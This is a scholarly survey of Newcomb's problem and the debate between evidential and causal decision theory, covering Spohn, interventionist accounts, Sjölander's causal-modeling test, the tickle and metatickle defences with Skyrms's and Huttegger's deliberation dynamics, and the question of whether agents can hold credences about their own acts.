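Spohn thinks the difference lies in what the common cause is. He imagines a world in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking, and neither smoking nor a gene causes it. He argues that a person who knew this should not have the desire, and hence should not smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem resembles this story more than it resembles the lesion case. In his diagram, the common cause is the participant's own decision, meaning the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. The decision leads to the act, and signs of the decision lead the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

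Spohn first argues for this with Gregory Kavka's 1983 *toxin puzzle*. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if by midnight you intend to drink, at noon tomorrow, a toxin that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check whether you intend to drink, and you keep the money whether or not you do. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and you know this tonight, so it is hard to form the intention. Spohn replies that the scientist asked you to be decided before midnight, and that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. An early decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The money outweighs the illness, so it is rational to make the decision and then drink without reconsidering.

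If Newcomb's problem works in the same way, CDT recommends taking one box. Suppose the option being assessed is the decision, which produces a matching forecast with probability 0.9 and always produces the matching act. The expected payoff is then $900,000 for deciding on one box and $101,000 for deciding on both. EDT gives the same figures, but here they are calculated from the decision's effects. Spohn still advises the person with the gene to smoke, because in that case her decision has no effect on her health.

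Spohn also explains how the usual diagram can mislead. If we leave out the decision, the act and the forecast are still correlated, so the shorter diagram needs an arrow between them. He draws it from the act to the forecast, although the forecast came first, and calls it a shadow arrow because it stands in for the missing decision and doesn't represent backwards causation. The direction matters because an arrow from the forecast to the act would disappear when we erased everything pointing to the act, and CDT would recommend both boxes again. Spohn defends his rule by saying that when a decision's effects occur makes no difference to the causal structure. That seems fair if the participant decides before the examination. If she decides afterwards, her decision doesn't influence the forecast, so there is nothing for the shadow arrow to represent.

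The argument therefore depends on when she decides. In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem the participant may first hear of the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn replies that deliberation may only reveal a commitment to taking one box that she already had. He compares this commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without having considered it. He admits that this "may be the weak part" of his account but insists that it is the only one.

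This is a serious weakness. Nearly everyone gives the same answer about polar bears at once, because other things they know settle it. People are much less steady about Newcomb's problem. Spohn himself says he was an ardent two-boxer from 1976 until a few years before he wrote the paper, so a predictor who had examined him in 1990 would have found no commitment to one box. Spohn also says that a participant is decided early enough "simply by being rational", and that the predictor observes her steady rationality. This assumes that one-boxing is rational. If two-boxing is rational, a predictor who observes the same steady rationality will leave the box empty.

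### Decisions as long processes

Viger and colleagues regard the interview and the choice as parts of one process, so they suggest taking its first stage as the common cause of the prediction and the choice. The participant's beliefs, desires and habits of reasoning at the time of the interview are enough, because they shape both what the predictor sees and how she later thinks. She needn't have made up her mind by then, and she may change it several times afterwards.

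They contrast her with a friend who plays in her place when she falls ill after the interview. They agree that the friend should take both boxes, since the predictor never examined the friend, but they complain that the two-boxer's argument applies equally to the contestant, as if the interview had never happened. A causal theorist can accept this description. Only the contestant's choice is evidence about the contents of the boxes, but neither person's choice can change the contents.

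The dispute is then about what would have happened if a participant had chosen differently. Two-boxers say that a one-boxer who won the million would have won $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Viger and colleagues argue that she would have taken both only if her psychology had been different, and that the predictor would then have noticed and left the box empty. Philosophers call a conditional like this *backtracking* because it changes the past to fit a different act. Lewis held that we ordinarily keep the past as it was and imagine a small departure from the laws of nature just before the act.

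Viger and colleagues answer Lewis with a dilemma that Terence Horgan had anticipated. If the small departure doesn't change the forecast, the forecast is now wrong, which contradicts the predictor's stipulated success. If the departure changes the forecast too, the box is empty, as they claim. The first half of the dilemma is convincing only if the predictor cannot fail. A predictor that is right 99 times in 100 is sometimes wrong, so imagining a mistake in a particular case doesn't contradict its record.

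They also try to weaken the two-boxer's argument with a comparison in which players may take $1,000 from one box before opening the other, but lifting the first lid usually opens a trap door that the million in the other box falls through. They suspect that very few two-boxers would risk it, even if the organisers had set the trap according to a reliable forecast. That is probably right, but a player who leaves the first lid shut keeps the million even if the trap is set, whereas in Newcomb's problem a participant whose opaque box is empty gains nothing by leaving the $1,000.

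The most direct objection to both accounts is that people can reconsider after the forecast. A participant might persuade herself to take one box, infer that the predictor must have forecast this, and then take both. Viger and colleagues reply that the plan itself leaves signs the predictor can detect. Even if everyone tried it, the predictor would foresee the switch and still be right 99 per cent of the time.

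This is a good reason not to expect to outwit the predictor. But it shows that the forecast correlates with late changes of mind, not that those changes influence it. Two-boxers already accept the correlation, since they expect to find the box empty. Viger and colleagues add that switching from one box to two at the last moment would be irrational because it would conflict with the participant's psychological history. But people can change their minds for reasons. A committed one-boxer who first hears the dominance argument in the deliberation room, and switches because it is convincing, has not become incoherent.

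So one-boxing is rational by CDT's standard for a participant who can decide before the examination. If she starts to deliberate only afterwards, the causal diagram is the same as in the lesion case, except that her disposition includes the way she reasons.

### Whether a foreseen choice can be an intervention

CDT's calculation treats the participant's choice as if something outside the diagram had set it. That is odd if the predictor foresaw the choice by studying what would cause it. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute between the two theories concerns this assumption. Both sides could use ordinary conditional probabilities and disagree only about whether to condition on the act or on an intervention that brings it about. An intervention has causes independent of the disposition, so it gives no evidence about the forecast. Someone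 who regards her choice as an intervention will therefore take both boxes even if she calculates as EDT does.

On this view, the theories disagree about how choices come about, not about what makes a choice rational. Hitchcock develops the proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* and applies it to stranger cases, including agents who have crystal balls or travel in time. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises three objections to the general approach in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*.

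Schwarz first doubts that a suitable intervention always exists. Suppose a participant's disposition completely determines her choice, and the predictor errs only because it reads the disposition imperfectly. Then nothing independent of the disposition can set her choice. She still has a decision to make, just as a robot does when its program fixes its output. A theory of rational choice shouldn't require its users to have a freedom that robots, and perhaps people, lack.

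An independent cause of the choice might also exist but be of the wrong kind. Random electrical fluctuations in a participant's muscles could occasionally move her hand to one box. They would count as interventions in the technical sense, because they are unrelated to her disposition. But she has no control over them, and what she should expect the boxes to contain if a twitch moves her hand is no guide to how she should choose.

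The remaining difficulty, which Schwarz takes from Reuben Stern, arises when an agent is unsure of the chances. Suppose that she gives equal credence to two hypotheses. According to one, the chance that she will intervene to perform some act is 0.9, and so is the chance of a good outcome that the act doesn't influence. According to the other, both chances are 0.1. Under each hypothesis the intervention and the outcome are independent. But if she learns that she has intervened, her credence in the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and her credence in the good outcome becomes

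```
0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
```

Before that it was 0.5. Conditioning on an intervention has given her good news about something she cannot affect, and CDT was supposed to ignore such news. Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, where each act is evidence of what most people do, has the same feature. Hitchcock avoids this problem by considering only agents who are certain of a single causal model.

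Schwarz's first remedy was to return to Lewis's version of CDT, with "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as the dependency hypotheses. That yields two-boxing without mentioning interventions. Schwarz later reported in *IDT again* that Stern had convinced him that "things are not so easy".

Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, keeps the notion of an intervention but allows agents to be more or less confident that they are intervening. His argument considers a predictor who could not be wrong in any possible case. With such a predictor, no cause independent of the disposition could set the act, because the forecast would then sometimes be wrong. The participant should therefore be certain that she is not intervening, and take account of what her choice indicates about the box. With an ordinary fallible predictor, she may be unsure whether she is intervening. This fits the common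 feeling that one-boxing becomes more reasonable as the predictor approaches perfection, though causal theorists usually resist that feeling.

Even a genuine intervention can be evidence about the forecast if the agent knows enough about what will follow. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern calls information about the later effects of one's act "exotic evidence" and shows that the causal Markov condition no longer guarantees causal advice to an agent who has it. Suppose a reliable source tells a participant that she will go home with either exactly $1,000,000 or exactly $1,000. She can now deduce that the forecast is correct, so if she takes one box, however she comes to do so, it must be full. Telling her that the predictor *will* be right this time, whatever she does, gives her the same information.

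Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of "intervention". It can mean an event with independent causes, and Schwarz and Stern show that a participant can't always assume there is such an event. It can also mean a step in a calculation, in which we replace whatever produces the act with a fixed value and work out what else would change. We can do that even for a program whose code completely determines its output, so a causal theorist needn't claim that the predictor's methods failed to cover the choice. But an evidential theorist can do the same calculation and will still ask why it should guide the choice.

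### Sjölander's test of a decision theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes a way to measure which theory does better. He objects that philosophers often declare one theory superior without defining what it is for a theory to perform well. His definition uses *structural equations*, in which each variable takes its value from its direct causes and a remainder that covers all other influences. For the smoking lesion, the equations are

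```
lesion  := f1(other causes of the lesion)
smoking := f2(lesion, other causes of smoking)
cancer  := f3(lesion, smoking, other causes of cancer)
utility := f4(smoking, cancer, other causes of utility)
```

The sign := means that the right-hand side causes the left. Sjölander leaves the functions unspecified and lets smoking affect cancer to keep the model general. An intervention that makes someone smoke deletes the second equation and replaces the smoking variable with "smokes" in the others.

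An *agent* in this framework is one complete set of values for the "other causes". Those values and the functions together determine whether the agent has the lesion, smokes and gets cancer, and what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A population is a distribution over such sets. Sjölander then adds two variables, the theory that an agent follows and the agent's beliefs about the world, which may be false. These two variables together determine the act.

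If everyone followed EDT or CDT, the lesion could affect who smoked only by changing which theory they followed or what they believed. The correlation in the population must therefore come at least partly from people who follow neither theory, or from a lesion that influences how people think. An agent who follows one of the theories has some reason to doubt that the statistics apply to her.

Sjölander measures a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker intervened on the theory people follow, rather than on their acts, and got everyone to adopt it, perhaps through education. He compares EDT and CDT, which he reads as maximising averages over the population, with his own *personal decision theory*, which tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected result for herself. If 60 per cent of people would be better off smoking and 40 per cent better off abstaining,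 with equal amounts at stake, then on his reading everyone who follows CDT smokes and 40 per cent lose out, whereas people who follow personal decision theory each do what suits them.

Sjölander proves that personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory, and CDT at least as well as EDT, assuming that agents have correct beliefs of the kind their theory uses and that the theory affects their utility only through their acts. The first assumption is extremely strong for personal decision theory, because a correct belief in his sense is knowledge of exactly what would happen to oneself under each act. Unsurprisingly, people who know this and choose accordingly do best. With ordinary uncertainty, the theory looks much like CDT as most philosophers understand it, which already uses the agent's credences about her own situation. Sjölander suspects that some authors have had this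 reading in mind, but he found no clear statement of it.

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption. In Sjölander's model, the predictor uses background facts such as age, sex and education, and may also detect signs of the agent's decision theory, for instance in eye movements or brain activity. The agent's decision theory can then affect the payout through the forecast as well as through the act, though the act itself does not affect the forecast. An agent who follows CDT or personal decision theory takes both boxes, while one who follows EDT takes only one if the predictor is accurate enough.

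Let Δ be the probability of a two-box forecast if everyone followed CDT, minus its probability if everyone followed EDT. Sjölander assumes that theories which lead to the same act also lead to the same forecasts. With the standard prizes, the difference in average payout is

```
CDT − EDT = $1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000
```

CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001, and EDT does better if it is above. Suppose the predictor forecasts two boxes for 90 per cent of people when everyone follows CDT and for 10 per cent when everyone follows EDT. People then receive an average of $101,000 under CDT and $900,000 under EDT. Now suppose the predictor relies only on birthplace and height, and fills half the boxes. Teaching people a new theory changes neither attribute, so Δ is 0, and the average payout is $501,000 under CDT and $500,000 under EDT.

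EDT's condition for taking one box has the same threshold of 0.001, but it uses the difference in forecasts between people who in fact choose differently, whereas Δ measures how forecasts would change if someone changed the theory that people follow. In the example with groups A and B, the first figure is 0.6, and the second is 0 unless the predictor collects new data or notices the training. This is again the difference between conditioning and intervening, but here the intervention is on the theory behind the act instead of the act itself.

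Mixed strategies can do better than following either theory, depending on how the predictor responds to them. Sjölander considers agents who take both boxes with some probability. The best probability depends on how quickly two-box forecasts become more common as that probability rises. If the predictor forecasts whichever act is more likely, agents who take both boxes 49 per cent of the time will always find the million and average $1,000,490.

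Sjölander's result gives a policy-maker a definite answer once Δ is known. It also explains why the arguments of Spohn and of Viger and colleagues seem strong when the predictor examines how people reason and weak when it looks up their height. It doesn't settle what a participant in the deliberation room should do, because the intervention changes her theory before the forecast and she chooses after the forecast.

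## Whether knowing your own motives cancels the evidence

A participant who starts deliberating after the forecast can no longer influence it through her disposition, but she may be able to discover that disposition. If she can, her choice of one box or two will give her no further evidence about the forecast, and EDT will recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. This is the tickle defence applied to Newcomb's problem. Its supporters want to keep EDT's formula without its strangest advice, such as to give up smoking even when it is harmless.

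### From a felt urge to known beliefs and desires

The defence works well in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose that, in the earlier population of 1,000, the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving. Of the 200 carriers, 175 have the craving, as do 100 of the 800 non-carriers. Whether or not they carry the lesion, 90 per cent of people with the craving smoke, and 10 per cent of people without it do. This gives 160 smokers among the carriers and 160 among the non-carriers, as before.

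Someone who notices the craving should put her chance of having the lesion at 175 in 275, or about 64 per cent, and her chance of cancer at about 42 per cent. This is bad news, but both chances are the same whether she smokes or abstains. With the earlier values for smoking and cancer, the expected value under EDT is now about −3.2 for smoking and −4.2 for abstaining, so someone following EDT would smoke.

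Participants in Newcomb's problem have no such feeling to go by. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines one, a tickle in the left little finger that occurs only when the million is in the box. He then explains how the philosopher Ellery Eells managed without it in the early 1980s. Eells replaced the feeling with a *metatickle*, a proposition that describes the agent's own beliefs and desires. For Newcomb's problem, the argument runs as follows:

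1. The participant's disposition affects her choice only through her beliefs and desires.
2. She knows what those beliefs and desires are.
3. Given that knowledge, her choice is no further evidence about her disposition.
4. Her choice was evidence about the forecast only because it was evidence about her disposition, so it is no longer evidence about the forecast.
5. EDT and CDT therefore use the same credences and both recommend two boxes.

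In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) expresses the argument in probabilities. Let D be the disposition that leads to one-boxing, T the metatickle, A the act of taking one box, and M the presence of the million.

```
P(A given T and D) = P(A given T and not-D)
P(D given T and A) = P(D given T and not-A)
P(M given T and A) = P(M given T)
```

In the first line, the disposition makes no difference to the choice once we know T. The second line follows from the first because independence is symmetric. The third also requires the disposition to be the only link between the choice and the forecast. Since the participant is certain of T, all her credences are already conditional on it.

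This argument closely resembles Bermúdez's claim that realistic agents can learn what the predictor knew. But as Gallow points out, Eells meant to defend EDT, not to deny that Newcomb problems exist.

Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* is the standard statement of EDT, reached a similar position without mentioning common causes. He held that people act on the credences and desires they have at the end of deliberation, not those they began with. A participant may start by thinking taking one box would be good news. By the time she is ready to act, she knows what she prefers, and Jeffrey thought she would then learn almost nothing new from the act.

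### Dispositions that shape the reasoning

Eells's first premise requires that the common cause not affect how the agent reasons. According to Khan, he thought a rational agent would believe that any such effect was negligible, because whatever made her rational, such as her training, would have an "overwhelming" influence. That is plausible for a lesion that gives people a taste for tobacco, but much less so for a predictor that may have studied how participants reason. Two people can agree about the boxes and want the money equally, yet one follows EDT and the other CDT. If the predictor can tell them apart, their choices are still evidence about the forecast even when we already know their beliefs and desires.

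A defender can reply that the metatickle should include the agent's decision rule, which she can also know. But if her beliefs, desires and rule together determine her choice, and she knows them all, she can work out what she will do. Her credence in the other act is then 0, and the usual definition of conditional probability leaves her probability of getting the million given that act undefined. If they don't determine her choice, something else does, such as which consideration happens to come to mind. The defence then works only if the predictor has no information about that other factor.

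### How much self-knowledge the defence needs

Jeffrey later offered a model we can use to measure how well a participant would have to know herself. In *Chapter 4: Decision*, he imagines an urn containing tickets marked "1" and "2" in an unknown proportion. The participant and the predictor each draw a ticket independently. Her ticket determines how many boxes she takes, and the predictor's determines the forecast. The urn represents her disposition. If she knew the proportion, her own ticket would give her no evidence about the predictor's.

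At first she considers every proportion equally likely. Her credence in a two-box forecast is then 2/3 if she takes both boxes and 1/3 if she takes one, so EDT favours one box by about $332,000. As she deliberates, her opinion shifts towards one end of the range. Jeffrey describes this shift with a number t, which starts at 0, and the gap between the two credences works out as

```
gap = 1 / (t + 3)
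```

With the standard prizes, EDT recommends both boxes only if the gap is below 0.001, so t must exceed 997. Jeffrey lets t rise by one every thousandth of a minute, so the participant changes her preference after about a minute's thought. But an opinion with t = 997 is as firm as one formed by watching 997 draws from the urn, all marked "2". A minute of introspection seems unlikely to tell anyone so much about herself. If the prize in the opaque box were only ten times the sure sum, a gap of 0.1 would be small enough, and she would need the equivalent of just seven such draws.

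David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge could not face a Newcomb problem, but he objected that decision theory should also advise partly rational agents, who may not know how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act. Huttegger answers that causal decision theory is demanding too, since its users must weigh every relevant causal relationship, and that it is reasonable to compare the best version of each theory. He adds, following Stalnaker, that people can have access to their beliefs without being able to put them into words.

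This is a fair defence of idealisation in general, but CDT and EDT don't need the same idealisation here. A follower of CDT will take both boxes even if she has no idea what motivates her, because she gets the $1,000 whatever the forecast was. A follower of EDT needs to know herself extremely well to reach the same answer.

### Reading an inclination and foreseeing a deliberation

Even perfect knowledge of your present inclination may not cancel the evidence your choice provides. Suppose that 100 participants start deliberating with the same beliefs, desires and slight leaning towards one box, and that they all know this. Afterwards, 60 take one box and 40 take both. What their choices indicate about the boxes' contents depends on what the predictor detected.

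| What the predictor detected | Full boxes among the 60 one-boxers | Full boxes among the 40 two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| The shared inclination | 60 | 40 |
| How each deliberation would end, with 90% accuracy for both groups | 54 | 4 |

A predictor that sees only the inclination must make the same prediction for everyone. It predicts one-boxing for all 100 participants and is correct for 60 of them. Every opaque box is full, so EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000. The tickle defence succeeds because the participants know everything the predictor used.

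If the predictor foresees how each deliberation will end, the million is there for 90 per cent of one-boxers and 10 per cent of two-boxers. EDT therefore favours one box by the usual $799,000, just as it would if the participants knew nothing about themselves. Both groups have the same inclination, so it can't account for the difference between them. In terms of Jeffrey's urn, this predictor gets a fairly reliable look at the participant's ticket instead of drawing its own.

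A participant may not know which kind of predictor she faces. If her credence that it foresees deliberations is q, the million is 0.8q more probable given that she takes one box than given that she takes both. This difference is above the 0.001 threshold whenever q is greater than 1 in 800. With these prizes, the defence works only if she is almost certain that the predictor saw nothing except what she already knows about herself.

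Some philosophers build the more powerful kind of prediction into the problem. Gallow reports that James Joyce requires the participant to be certain that she will perform an act if and only if her brain was earlier in a corresponding state, which is correlated with the forecast. She can therefore always infer the state from her act. Knowing her motives makes the act uninformative only if she could already infer the state from them.

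One can therefore consistently accept the tickle defence for lesions and reject it for predictors, as Ahmed does in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He discusses the defence in a chapter on realistic cases, right after the medical cases, where a gene or lesion would plausibly work by changing what people want. He treats Newcomb's problem separately, accepts that the two theories conflict there, and sides with EDT.

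### Deliberation as a process over time

A defender of Eells can object that the 100 participants don't keep the same attitudes. By the end, the 60 prefer one box, the 40 prefer both, and each knows their own preference. We then need to know whether someone who follows EDT throughout and learns about herself as she goes will end up preferring both boxes.

Brian Skyrms studied this in the 1980s by treating deliberation as continuous change. Let x be the participant's credence that she will eventually take both boxes. In the rule that Huttegger calls Skyrms' law of motion, x moves towards whichever act currently has the higher value according to EDT:

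```
x rises   if V(both boxes) > V(one box)
x falls   if V(both boxes) < V(one box)
x is still if they are equal
```

If her credences in the million given each act never change, x falls until she is sure she will take one box. Skyrms therefore added Eells's idea that self-knowledge weakens the evidence. He assumed that the gap between the two credences shrinks continuously to zero as x approaches 0 or 1, because someone nearly sure of what she will do knows her own attitudes.

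Suppose the gap is 3.2x(1 − x), which makes it 0.8 when she is evenly undecided. EDT then strongly favours one box, so x falls. The gap shrinks as x falls, and when x is about 0.03 per cent the gap reaches 0.001, the two acts have equal value, and deliberation stops. If x fell any further, two-boxing would look better and x would rise again. Only a participant who starts out more than 99.97 per cent sure of taking both boxes will become certain of doing so.

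Everyone else stops just short of one-boxing, in Skyrms's words "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". EDT then arguably permits both acts, while CDT still forbids one-boxing, so the defence fails to make the theories agree.

Eells replied in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation* (1984). As Huttegger describes the reply, Eells gave up Skyrms' law and let the agent's urgency to act move her out of the state of indecision. Huttegger objects that impatience is not part of EDT, so adding it amounts to a new decision theory. He also doubts that urgency would favour taking two boxes over taking one.

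### Huttegger's independence dynamics

Huttegger keeps Skyrms' law and changes the other assumption. Skyrms tied the weakening of the evidence to near-certainty about the act. Huttegger thinks that deliberation might end in indecision, and that the evidence should disappear by then all the same. He therefore lets the two credences in the million change separately from x, under what he calls the *independence dynamics*:

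```
if P(M given one box) > P(M given both boxes):
    P(M given one box) falls and P(M given both boxes) rises
if P(M given one box) < P(M given both boxes):
    P(M given one box) rises and P(M given both boxes) falls
if they are equal:
    they remain equal
```

Suppose the credences start at 0.9 and 0.1, and each round of reflection halves the gap. Huttegger does not specify the speed, so the halving is only an illustration.

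| Rounds of reflection | Gap | EDT's advantage for one box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | $799,000 |
| 5 | 0.025 | $24,000 |
| 9 | 0.00156 | $562.50 |
| 10 | 0.00078 | −$218.75 |

For nine rounds she becomes more confident that she will take one box. In the tenth, two-boxing becomes the better act, and from then on she moves towards it until she is certain that she will take both boxes. Huttegger shows that this happens from nearly any starting point, whatever the exact speeds, provided that the gap keeps closing and doesn't open again.

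In Skyrms's model she would have stopped deliberating when the two acts had equal value. Huttegger sees no reason to stop there, since her act is still evidence about the million and further reflection might reveal more about her motives. He also shows that even a slight further weakening of the evidence would move her from that point towards taking both boxes. This is a good criticism, because two acts can be equally attractive even when the agent has not learned everything relevant about herself.

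Her final belief about the box depends on details that Huttegger leaves open. If the two credences always add up to 1, she ends with even odds on the million. If they can vary independently, she may instead become sure that she will take two boxes and that the opaque one is empty.

### When the evidence might not disappear

The independence dynamics assumes that the gap closes, but Huttegger accepts that it sometimes won't. Deliberation may repeat itself without producing new information. The participant may also believe that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can discover. If the gap stays large for either reason, she may take one box. For her to take both, the gap only has to fall below 0.001.

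In the favourable case, which Huttegger calls acting with *integrity*, an agent bases her choice only on her credences, her desires and a decision rule she regards as correct. Someone who thinks that hidden factors also influence her choice is not necessarily irrational, but she doesn't see herself as a fully effective agent. Huttegger concludes that EDT and CDT disagree only for people in this position. He adds that a causal theorist in the same position would choose correctly but perhaps for the wrong reasons, since she too would believe that something other than her reasons was influencing her choice.

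However, integrity may not be enough to cancel the evidence. Suppose one of the 60 participants has settled on one box and knows it. The predictor is 90 per cent accurate, so her credence in the million is 0.9 if she takes one box. Her credence if she takes both depends on how that would happen. If her hand slipped in a way nobody could foresee, the million would still be 90 per cent likely, and the gap between the two credences would be zero, as Huttegger expects. If she reconsidered at the last minute, and the predictor foresees late reconsiderations as accurately as other choices, her credence would be 0.1. She can act entirely on her own reasons and still not know what she will choose until she has finished thinking, whereas a predictor that simulated her would already have computed her choice.

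Neal's condition rules out the independence dynamics, because nothing a participant learns while deliberating may change how accurate she expects the forecast to be. With R at 0.9, her credence that the million is there stays at 0.9 if she takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both, so EDT still favours taking one box. Huttegger's result therefore doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it. It is better evidence that people who know themselves very well would find it hard to satisfy Neal's definition.

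Jeffrey eventually concluded in *Chapter 4: Decision* that Newcomb problems are not real decisions. He considered a smoker who believes that a gene gives him either a 90 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of continuing to smoke. Jeffrey thought this smoker is finding out what he is already committed to and has nothing left to decide. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replied that a deliberating agent can create evidence about her own act that outweighs any earlier correlation. He concluded that Newcomb problems are real decisions and counterexamples to EDT.

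### Problems where neither act dominates

Eells's argument has another gap, even if we grant that the act stops being evidence. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, shows this with a cinema-goer who wants popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. She also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal signal exactly when there is popcorn, and that she will almost certainly not go to the lobby unless the signal influences her. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn.

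Sobel gives no figures, so suppose that finding popcorn is worth 10 to her and a wasted trip −10, while staying in her seat is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. She thinks she has a 1 per cent chance of going. Her credence in popcorn is 95 per cent if she goes and 0.1 per cent if she stays, which makes it about 1 per cent overall. Under EDT, going has a value of 9 and staying about 0, so EDT recommends going. Under CDT, going has a value of about −9.8 and staying about 0, so CDT recommends staying.

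A follower of EDT now begins to expect that she will go, and so becomes more confident that there is popcorn. Suppose that by the end her act is no longer evidence of anything. She is nearly sure there is popcorn, so going still looks best. A follower of CDT who starts with the same credences becomes more confident that she will stay and that there is no popcorn. They act differently even though neither ends up treating her act as evidence. This cannot happen in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is then better however confident one is that the million is there.

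The subliminal signal is a weak point in the example. If the cinema-goer notices that a calculation, not the signal, is moving her, going should stop being evidence of popcorn before her confidence rises. But Sobel mentions another version, in which the manager reliably predicts demand and stocks popcorn to match. This manager would have foreseen the calculation too, so the difficulty disappears. Evidentialists can then answer that going is the sensible choice, for the same reason that they take one box. That answer defends EDT's advice but gives up the claim that EDT and CDT agree. In *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988), Sobel later allowed that attention to metatickles might plausibly prevent disagreement between ideal agents, but argued that they would still disagree in some problems without a dominant act.

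Khan finds a similar gap in Huttegger's model, using a story about a traveller who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted her choice and will be waiting in the city he predicted. Survival is worth 10 and death 0, and fleeing subtracts 1 in either case. The traveller's credence that Death is in Aleppo starts at 0.01 given that she stays and 0.99 given that she flees. If deliberation brings both to their average of 0.5, staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, so EDT makes her certain to stay.

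By contrast, a causal theorist who updates her credences while deliberating stops when the two acts are equally good. That happens when her credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45. She is then still undecided, but leans slightly towards staying. Huttegger's model could produce the same result, but only if the evidence weakened along a very particular path and at the right speed. Once the evidence is gone, EDT and CDT use the same formula, but the traveller's answer also depends on her final credence about where Death is, which the tickle defence does not determine.

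## Whether you can predict your own choice while making it

The traveller's credence that Death is in Aleppo depends partly on how likely she thinks she is to go there. The latter is an *act credence*, a credence about an act that the agent is still deliberating about. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that a deliberating agent should have no act credences because, in Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction.

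In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes two versions of the thesis that you can't predict your own choice while making it. The weak thesis is that someone choosing between acts isn't certain which one she will perform. The strong thesis is that she has no credence about it at all, not even 50 per cent. Levi and Spohn defend the strong thesis. Levi applies it only to the choice she is making now. On his view, she may have credences about what she will choose next year, and other people may have credences about what she will choose today.

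### Betting on your own act

Philosophers often measure credences by bets. Suppose someone would pay at most 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Her *betting rate*, the ratio of price to prize, is 0.2, and so is her credence in rain. Frank Ramsey, who helped found the modern theory of credence in the 1920s, built his account on this idea, and Spohn and Levi also start from it.

Suppose an agent is choosing between act A, worth 10 to her, and act B, worth 8. Someone offers her a ticket that costs 1 and pays 5 if she does B.

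```
no ticket, do A:  10
no ticket, do B:  8
ticket, do A:     10 − 1     = 9
ticket, do B:     8 − 1 + 5  = 12
```

Before she was offered the bet, she would have done A. Now her best plan is to buy the ticket and do B. If she buys it, we can't conclude that she already thought B at least 20 per cent likely, because the ticket gave her a new reason to do B.

As Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument, the agent cares only about the ticket's net gain (the prize minus the price). In this example, any ticket with a net gain above 2 makes B the better act.

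| Ticket on B | Price ÷ prize | Net gain | Value of buying it and doing B | Better than 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, pays 5 | 0.2 | 4 | 12 | Yes |
| Costs 0.25, pays 1.25 | 0.2 | 1 | 9 | No |
| Costs 12, pays 15 | 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Yes |

She accepts one ticket at a ratio of 0.2, refuses another at the same ratio, and accepts a third at 0.8. No single betting rate fits this pattern, so if credences are betting rates, she has no credence that she will do B.

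Levi instead considers a ticket that pays 5 if she does the better act, A. She can pay up to 5 for it, do A, and still end up with 10, so her betting rate for A is 1. If that rate is her credence, she is certain that she will do A. Levi also holds that an act is not a real option for someone who is certain that she won't do it. B would then not be an option, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by rejecting act credences.

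Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, objects to several steps of this argument in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). A rational agent needn't be certain that she will choose rationally, since she has evidence that she sometimes makes mistakes. Even if she were certain, she might still need time to work out which act is rational. She could also be certain that she will order red wine while still being able to order white.

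Rabinowicz's main objection is that buying a ticket on an act is different from deciding to do it. In the first example, suppose the agent would do A without the ticket, and let q be her credence that she would do B if she bought it. Buying the ticket is then worth

```
12q + 9(1 − q) = 9 + 3q
```

This is more than 10 only if q is above 1/3. If she doubts that she would follow through, she should refuse the ticket. Rabinowicz compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but won't accelerate if he might fail to change lanes.

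Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that this doubt doesn't apply to his example. Buying the ticket and doing the act are a single option, and an agent who has that option must believe that she would carry it out if she chose it. If she considers the ticket separately, as a bet on something she doesn't control, she is no longer deliberating about the act. This is a good reply if she makes both choices at once. If she buys the ticket now and chooses the act later, the doubt is reasonable, but Levi already allows credences about later choices.

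Rabinowicz also imagines a ticket that the agent will forget as soon as she has bought it. The ticket would give her no reason to do B, so the price she would pay for it might reveal her credence. A defender of the strong thesis can answer that someone who makes both choices at the same moment has no time to forget. But bets are imperfect measures even of ordinary credences. When a stranger offers you a bet, you may suspect that he knows something you don't, and your credence changes, but we don't infer that you had no credence before the offer.

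The betting argument therefore shows that bets can't measure act credences in the usual way. A thermometer that heats a tiny drop of water can't measure how warm the drop was, but the drop still had a temperature. Only someone who thinks a credence is just a disposition to bet has to conclude that act credences don't exist. Levi himself accepts that an agent could have them without incoherence, but he objects that they would be "a useless epiphenomenon", a by-product with no role in her deliberation.

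### Whether act credences have a use

Critics call act credences idle because neither EDT nor CDT uses the probability of an act in calculating that act's expected value. Spohn concludes that we have no reason to include act credences in decision theory.

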